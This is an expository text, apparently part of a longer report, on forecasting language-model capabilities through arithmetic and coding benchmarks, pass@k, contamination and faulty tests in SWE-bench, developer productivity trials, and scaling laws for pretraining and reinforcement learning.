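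Partial credit also measures something different from the ability to add. An answer of 7,998 instead of 8,998 has only one wrong digit but is off by 1,000. Someone who needs the exact total benefits little as per-digit accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 but a great deal as it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the abrupt change is real for them even if the model improved gradually.

The finer measure is still useful for forecasting. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had already found that the probability models assigned to the correct answers improved while their scores were still very low. But they could not use that improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. A forecaster would also need to know how the finer measure will grow and how it translates into correct answers. OpenAI later attempted a formal prediction of this kind for GPT-4.

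Researchers still disagree about whether some jumps remain under any measure. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes research that compares models by their error in predicting text instead of their size. On certain tasks, ability appeared only once that error fell below a threshold, even with a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that pass-or-fail marking can create false jumps, but reports discontinuous behaviour in small models with continuous measures too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

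*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checks that apply well to arithmetic. A claimed jump is more convincing if it persists under a different measure, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard problems are examined separately, and if researchers can find a new mechanism inside the larger model. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic partly persists under a different measure. Brown and colleagues' tests also support it across different prompts, since the largest model was far ahead whether it was given 50 examples, one or none.

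### Addition in later models

Models no longer need close to 175 billion parameters to add short numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models on simple addition, without extra training on arithmetic. Meta's Llama 3 scored 100% at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 scored 99% with 7 billion, and Google's Gemma 2 scored 98.5% with 9 billion. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had solved only 12% of two-digit sums. The tests differ, but the gap is so large that better training must account for much of it. Anyone who assumed that arithmetic would always require the model sizes it needed in 2020 would have expected good results only from much larger models.

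The same study also found that Llama 3 processes digit positions separately when it adds, even though its vocabulary has single tokens for numbers such as 147. This is better evidence of a general method than a high score alone, and it means that multi-digit tokens do not by themselves prevent accurate addition.

A perfect score on short sums is the maximum the test allows, so it does not show how many digits a model could add unaided. For long sums, a current model can write out its working or run a short program. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) had already tested both methods with GPT-3 on numbers of up to 30 digits. A score on long arithmetic therefore means little unless the evaluator states which of these aids the model had. Researchers now more often test leading models on competition and research mathematics.

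## Early code-writing models

A computer can easily grade programs by running them and comparing their output with the right answers. Researchers published three tests of this kind between 2021 and 2023. GPT-3 scored 0.06% on one and 0% on another, and the best model at the time scored about 2% on the third. By September 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up version of the third test was 97%. It is harder to tell whether the models became useful to programmers at the same rate.

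### APPS and HumanEval

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from programming websites and kept half for testing. The easiest involve tasks like counting the vowels in a string, and the hardest come from programming contests. A model reads the description and writes a Python program, which counts as a solution only if it passes every test case. Problems have 21 test cases on average.

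| Model | Parameters | Problems solved | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 0.40% | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 0.68% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 1.12% | 10.2% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The smallest of the four models solved over six times as many problems as GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters. The other three models had extra training on APPS problems, whereas GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3's score therefore reflects how it was prepared more than what a model of its size could learn.

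Hendrycks and colleagues also looked for signs of improvement among models that scored near zero. As models got stronger, they passed more individual test cases and their syntax errors fell exponentially. The researchers concluded that models were "now beginning to learn how to code", although the best had solved barely 1% of the problems.

Wrong programs can pass test cases by luck, however, especially when the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no". GPT-Neo passed 12 problems that had only two test cases, but a manual check found that eight of those programs were wrong. It also passed six problems that had three test cases, one of them with a wrong program. That makes nine false passes, and its overall score corresponds to only about 56 solved problems.

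Two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a short function from a description. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, where programmers share code, already contained solutions to many published ones. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, solved 28.8% on the first attempt.

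Codex had 12 billion parameters, and a GPT model of the same size without the extra training also solved none of the problems. Anyone extending the trend of the GPT models would have predicted another zero, because those models lacked code to learn from. There was already more encouraging evidence from outside OpenAI. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved over 11% of the problems after training on text that was 8% GitHub code.

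### Counting several attempts

When Codex wrote 100 programs for each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems. This measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass the tests. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains no correct one. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems.

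Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two are correct. Its pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 56 of them include neither correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Chen and colleagues show that treating 20% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67% here, underestimates pass@5 on average.

Giving models more attempts at each problem can separate models that score about equally badly with one. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of solving each HumanEval problem per attempt and another has a 1% chance. With one attempt at each of the 164 problems, the weaker model will probably solve none and the stronger model one or two, which is too small a difference to rank them. With 100 attempts per problem, they are expected to solve about 10% and 63% of the problems at least once.

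OpenAI's Codex solved 0.02% of the contest problems in APPS with one attempt at each, 1.05% with 100 and 3.23% with 1,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) tested repeated attempts outside programming, giving four small models up to 10,000 attempts at two BIG-Bench tasks that were very hard for them. The models answered most of the questions correctly at least once.

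OpenAI trained Codex in eight sizes, which form a scaling trend.

| Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

(The 72.3% comes from the paper's detailed results, and the 70.2% from its abstract.)

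Using only the six smallest models' one-attempt scores, a forecaster who extended a straight line through the percentages would have predicted 27% for the largest model, close to its actual score. A line through the log-odds would have given 54%, which is too high, whereas the same method predicted far too low a score for GPT-3's arithmetic. With 100 attempts, the two methods give 66% and 77%, and the actual score falls between them. The choice of scale mattered less with 100 attempts because the scores were further above zero.

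The GPT models that were not trained on code stayed near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem, so pass@100 would not have shown how close they were to succeeding.

The method also depends on an automatic check, such as a test suite, that can find the correct program among the 100 with almost no effort. OpenAI measured the difference this makes with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the program the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%, so a user without tests would have got only a small part of the benefit. Repeated guessing will eventually hit the right answer if a question has only a few possible answers, and more attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass a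 weak set of tests.

### AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that generates a very large number of programs for a contest problem, up to a million in some experiments. AlphaCode runs them on the examples in the problem description and discards those that fail, about 99%. A separate model then generates more test inputs, and AlphaCode groups the remaining programs by their outputs. It submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. Grouping helps because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

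The researchers tested AlphaCode in simulations of ten contests held on the website Codeforces in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. It finished slightly below the middle, with 54.3% of participants doing better on average. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months.

AlphaCode solved more problems when it generated more programs, but each further gain required ten times as many. On a separate set of contest problems, with ten submissions allowed per problem, its largest model solved 16.9% from 1,000 programs, 23.9% from 10,000, 28.2% from 100,000 and 31.8% from a million. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so their lead over smaller models widened as the number of programs grew.

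Li and colleagues also found that weak tests had inflated earlier results. In existing collections of contest problems, 30–60% of the programs that passed were wrong. They added tests until only 4% of passing programs were wrong.

### What the researchers said at the time

The people who built these systems and tests openly reported how limited the models were. In July 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues wrote that "a strong student who completes an introductory computer science course" should solve more of HumanEval than Codex, even though Codex had been trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code. In early 2022 Yujia Li and colleagues wrote that language models "still perform poorly when evaluated on more complex, unseen problems". They distinguished turning instructions into a few lines of code from working out an algorithm, and presented AlphaCode as progress on the harder task. In October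 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues reported that models could not do ordinary repairs in a large program. The best model could solve "a mere 1.96%" of real software problems, and only the simplest.

These statements were all correct about the level of capability, and none predicted that it would stay low. Jimenez's team thought their test would be useful for tracking progress because the first scores were so poor.

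As a forecast, the comparison with a student would soon have been wrong. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores, with one attempt per problem, of 47% for a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, and 69.5% for a version of Meta's Code Llama. Two years earlier, Codex had needed 100 attempts per problem to do as well as Code Llama. This would be expected if training had made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, but a single match between two scores is weak evidence for that. OpenAI also used much smaller models to forecast part of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before GPT-4 was finished.

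### SWE-bench from 2% to 97%

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced invented exercises with 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) and ended with a change that the project accepted. The model receives the issue and the code from before the change, about 438,000 lines on average, and has to write its own fix. The fix passes if tests that failed before now succeed and everything else still works. The model never sees the tests.

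Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96%, and GPT-4-turbo solved 1.31%. The scores were low partly because a simple search program picked the files for the model to read. With a medium-sized limit on their length, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%, and when the researchers also removed most of the irrelevant code, it solved 5.9%.

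A finer measure than the share of issues solved would have misled an observer here. SWE-Llama, a model that the researchers trained for this task, produced patches that fitted the existing code 54% of the time, compared with 43% for Claude 2, but it solved only 0.70% of the issues.

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, eight months after Claude 2, scored 3.79% in the same setup. A straight line through the two percentages would reach 50% in about 2041, and a line through their log-odds would reach it in 2027. Models reached about 50% before the end of 2024, though on an easier version of the test. Two points are a poor basis for any trend, but the larger problem was that developers changed the setup by turning models into agents that could search the code, edit files and run commands, which neither extrapolation included.

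The easier version is SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that OpenAI selected in August 2024 after software engineers had screened out those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The gain from Claude 2's 1.96% to a recent score therefore reflects better tools and a better set of problems as well as better models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* provides more comparable scores, because the company gave 88 combinations of model and software the same problems, nearly always with the same simple tool. The November 2025 version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, and the February 2026 version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8%. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, and Vals AI retired the test as saturated.

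By February 2026, the best reported scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a plateau. Then the failure rate on Vals AI's list fell from about 21% to 3%. The resulting 97% score is mostly on small jobs, though, since 91% of the problems would take a person less than an hour by Vals AI's breakdown. METR's time horizons are meant to measure how models do on longer tasks.

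### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI instead attributed the plateau to faults in the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests passed only if the solution had a function named get_annotation, though any other name would have worked. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

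The second fault was contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some descriptions. In another case, the hidden tests required a setting that the description left out, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

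Unfair tests lower the highest achievable score, so progress seems to slow as models approach it. Leaked answers raise scores, and they make the slope too steep if newer models have memorized more of them than older ones did. If every model has memorized the same amount, the level is too high but the slope may be roughly right.

Faulty problems and memorization can also combine. The audit identified about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) as faulty, and OpenAI called these extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 84%. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what the programmers wanted, but OpenAI's findings make memorization a likely explanation for others, so the last part of the rise in scores is the least trustworthy.

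A change in the testing software can also distort the slope. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 that significantly raised models' scores. Epoch AI retested the key models and left older results off its main graph. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it ran into the same trouble within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026. It considered almost 30% of the tests broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space and the hidden test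 expected two. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15–24% of the problems as unsolvable. A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure unless models can pass many broken tests.

Companies have since built tests that are harder to memorise. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a test built from private code licensed from businesses. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 38.8% in September. The test has only ten tasks and one round of results, so it gives a rough level and no slope. Still, it suggests that models scoring 97% on familiar public projects may do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

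### Did programmers get faster?

METR tested whether AI tools made developers faster in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

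METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new developers 4% less. The plausible ranges ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. Both ranges include no effect.

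The returning group's change from 19% slower to 18% faster looks like a steep slope, and the true one may be steeper. Developers who expected AI to help a lot had become reluctant to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made their recorded times less reliable.

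The missing tasks were the ones where AI was likely to save the most time. If this bias grows as the tools improve, the trial will increasingly understate progress, much as a saturated benchmark does. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much, and is now redesigning the study. Shorter, more intensive experiments or fixed tasks would make it harder for people to leave out the work that AI does best.

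### Would a project accept the code?

One reason for the slowdown in 2025 may be that code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work. To measure this, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 fixes by AI models for SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

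METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

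The evidence about slopes is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference was large in the Sphinx project and reversed in scikit-learn. Five models are too few to settle whether the gap between test scores and acceptance was widening.

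The reviews also showed progress that an accept-or-reject score would miss. Reviewers accepted hardly any more fixes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a much larger share of Opus's failures were due to code quality instead of failed tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. The study did not let models revise their work after criticism, as they could in practice, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

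The gap persisted in newer models. Senior SWE-Bench, a Snorkel AI benchmark, scores whether code works and whether it is well designed. In July 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of the tasks but well-designed ones to only 15.9%. Fable 5 produced fewer working solutions (46.5%) but more well-designed ones (29.1%), so which model ranks higher depends on the measure. Design is also hard to judge consistently. Three weeks later, Snorkel AI (2026) changed the benchmark, and GPT-5.5's score for well-designed solutions became 29.5%, while three newer models tied at 34.7%.

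In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work that November. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its overall capability ranking.

### How much code AI writes

Programmers have adopted the tools anyway. In February 2026, METR estimated that about 4% of GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) came from Anthropic's Claude Code. The share for all AI tools must be higher, since this figure covers only one product and leaves out code that people pasted in from a chatbot and committed under their own names.

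Commit counts show how much a tool is used, but they don't measure the value of the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on productivity, makes the same point about a study inside Anthropic, where engineers reported large gains and completed more changes per day. The review also cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Some of the time that AI saved in writing code was therefore offset by extra work for the people who checked it.

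## Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI used smaller models, trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text and how often it would solve certain programming problems. GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Nobody had published a forecast of Codex's score from its smaller versions before OpenAI tested Codex.

### A scaling law, term by term

Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a probability of 10% costs 2.3 nats. Averaged over a large sample of text, the loss falls with training compute in a regular way:

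L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. More compute reduces the rest of the loss, aC^(−b), which equals a when C = 1 and shrinks at a rate set by b.

For example, let a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, and measure compute in multiples of the smallest training run. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a fifth of the reducible part of the loss.

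| Compute | Reducible part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

A forecaster could estimate the constants from the first three runs and predict the last row. But a law with a = 1.2, b = 0.08 and c = 0.8 matches those three runs to within 0.004, and it predicts a value 0.024 lower at 10,000 and 0.054 lower at a million. Small runs are poor evidence about c, which matters more in longer-range forecasts.

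In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models also need careful tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

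Choices like these have misled the field before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text, and developers trained several large models on too little text as a result. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Later work traced much of the disagreement to details that matter most in small models.

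### What OpenAI predicted

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss was almost exactly on the predicted curve, though the report shows this only in a graph and gives no figure for the error.

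The second forecast concerned the 164 problems of HumanEval and used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the law is

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

This law has no irreducible term, so pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, steady improvement can look sudden. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, and the smallest model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The next five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would solve it in 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% of attempts.

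The method needs problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows only the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

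The 15 omitted problems were those with pass rates closest to zero, where a forecast would have been most informative about new abilities. OpenAI also published no advance forecast of GPT-4's score on the whole test (67%) or of its exam results, such as its rank around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The company says it registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, but outsiders saw them only afterwards and could not repeat the exercise without knowing how much compute GPT-4 used.

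### Hindsight neglect

The same report includes a trend that pointed the wrong way. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest with a $100,000 top prize for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on their tasks.

In hindsight neglect, one task from the contest, a model must decide whether a bet was worth taking. If a bet has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50, it gains $85 on average, so a player who took it and lost still made the right decision. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt begins with solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It ends with a question about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned only to check whether the player won gets all the examples right but the question wrong.

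Accuracy on this task fell as OpenAI's earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 scored 100%. A plausible explanation is that the middle-sized models were good enough to pick up the misleading pattern but not to work out the average gain.

Four months before GPT-4's release, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reported that on six of eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, scores fell as models grew, then rose again in sufficiently large ones. One worked example in the prompt made every declining trend flat or U-shaped. A decline across small models was therefore weak evidence about larger ones, and it depended on the prompt.

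### PassUntil

OpenAI's report did not explain how to measure tiny pass rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* proposes a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering a problem until r of its answers are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. Such a small r makes the estimates too high on average, by a factor of about two when r is 2 and the true rate is very low.

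The method's scaling law follows from the one for loss. A model's chance of writing a whole answer is the product of its chances of getting each token right. If the loss on every token falls as the same power of model size N, with no irreducible part, the success rate is

success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

Here c is a positive, problem-specific constant, not the irreducible loss. This has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval, with size in place of compute.

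The team trained two series of models and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting a single curve to the average score and fitting a separate curve to each problem.

| Test (model series) | Actual score | One curve for the test | A curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
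| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The abstract highlights the first result, where the separate curves missed the actual score by only 0.05%. On Emoji Movie, a task of identifying films from emojis, they missed by 19% and did worse than the single curve. The forecasts also covered only a short range. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model needed only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. The experiment is good evidence that repeated sampling can detect progress near zero, but it does not test an extrapolation nearly as long as OpenAI's thousandfold one.

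On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rose faster with model size than the law allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The researchers prove that if each reasoning step follows the law, the need for several steps cannot explain the acceleration, because the hardest step would eventually slow improvement on the whole task. They suggest instead that larger models use a better internal method. This fits the curves, but they did not look for such methods inside the models. Anyone extrapolating from the early part of these curves would have underestimated the larger models, as with GPT-3's three-digit addition.

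### Making an ability appear early

PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found another way to get information from models that score no better than chance. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on the task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more task data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

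The researchers took copies of OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of its training. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise. They then extrapolated to the few examples that fit in a prompt to estimate the loss at which the ability would emerge without fine-tuning, and checked this estimate against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

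On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual point. That margin can cover a wide range of model sizes. The researchers calculate that 0.15 nats separate Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from a hypothetical version with 325 billion. They also measured how early the method works by leaving out the better-trained copies. For MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method gave correct predictions from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute, but it needed about half for two other tests.

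They also predicted that real success on APPS would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 solved just 0.16% of the problems with one attempt each. Meta never released a Llama 2 of the predicted size, so the forecast remains untested.

### Predictions across public models

Few researchers can afford to train a whole family of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. It combined each model's scores on standard tests into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first number, a kind of general ability score, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much compute they needed to reach the same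 level.

The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves that predict scores on harder tasks from the three numbers. They used 47 weaker models to fit the curves and 30 stronger ones to test them. On four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, the curves predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute alone did. The researchers divided the models by strength, so this was not quite a backtest, which would use only data available at an earlier date. But they also published their formulas in May 2024, and the formulas still worked well when the team tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

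With the same approach, they used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents. Unlike OpenAI's prediction, theirs also required GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those simpler scores.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Successful forecasts may concern unusually predictable tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

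The trends also changed with the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another that offered fewer answer choices. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and one simple type of curve, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. A task with a sharp S-shaped rise counts as a failure even if another formula could fit it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to continue a model's record of past scores and losses. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. Even a small average error can include large misses on the few tasks where scores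 rise suddenly.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A larger model might raise the probability of the right option from 20% to 30% but that of one wrong option from 25% to 40%, and so still pick the wrong one.

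### Reinforcement learning

The laws for GPT-4 concerned pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe progress during this stage with an S-shaped curve:

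R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000.

Each training method has its own ceiling, however. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs varied by only 0.02. A forecast for one method can therefore be badly wrong for another. The researchers also fitted the curve to results on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest case.

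Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve, which levels off, with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which does not. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so the early data could not show whether progress was about to level off. After that, the straight line did better for a model trained only on mathematics, and the S-shaped curve did better for one trained on mathematics and code.

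Longer forecasts have worked in simpler settings. In two game environments, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of training with up to 100 times more compute. Elo ratings were much easier to predict than average game scores, so the choice of measurement scale mattered here too.

The result of reinforcement learning also depends on the quality of the pretrained model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested ten model sizes on puzzles, with pretraining budgets that varied by a factor of 1,000. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still performed better after fine-tuning on worked solutions, the step before reinforcement learning. A scaling law for reinforcement learning alone does not account for this advantage.

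### Compute spent while answering

A model can also use more compute on each question, by making several attempts or by reasoning for longer. The slope for one attempt can differ from the slope for many. In most of the cases that Cheng and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning raised the chance of success on the first try but lowered the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Training had made the model favour fewer strategies, and some problems could be solved only with one of the others. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

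*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) combines training compute C and the number of attempts k in one formula for the pass rate Q:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts grow with training. For single attempts on HumanEval, a simple power law in compute was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or about 5% of the score.

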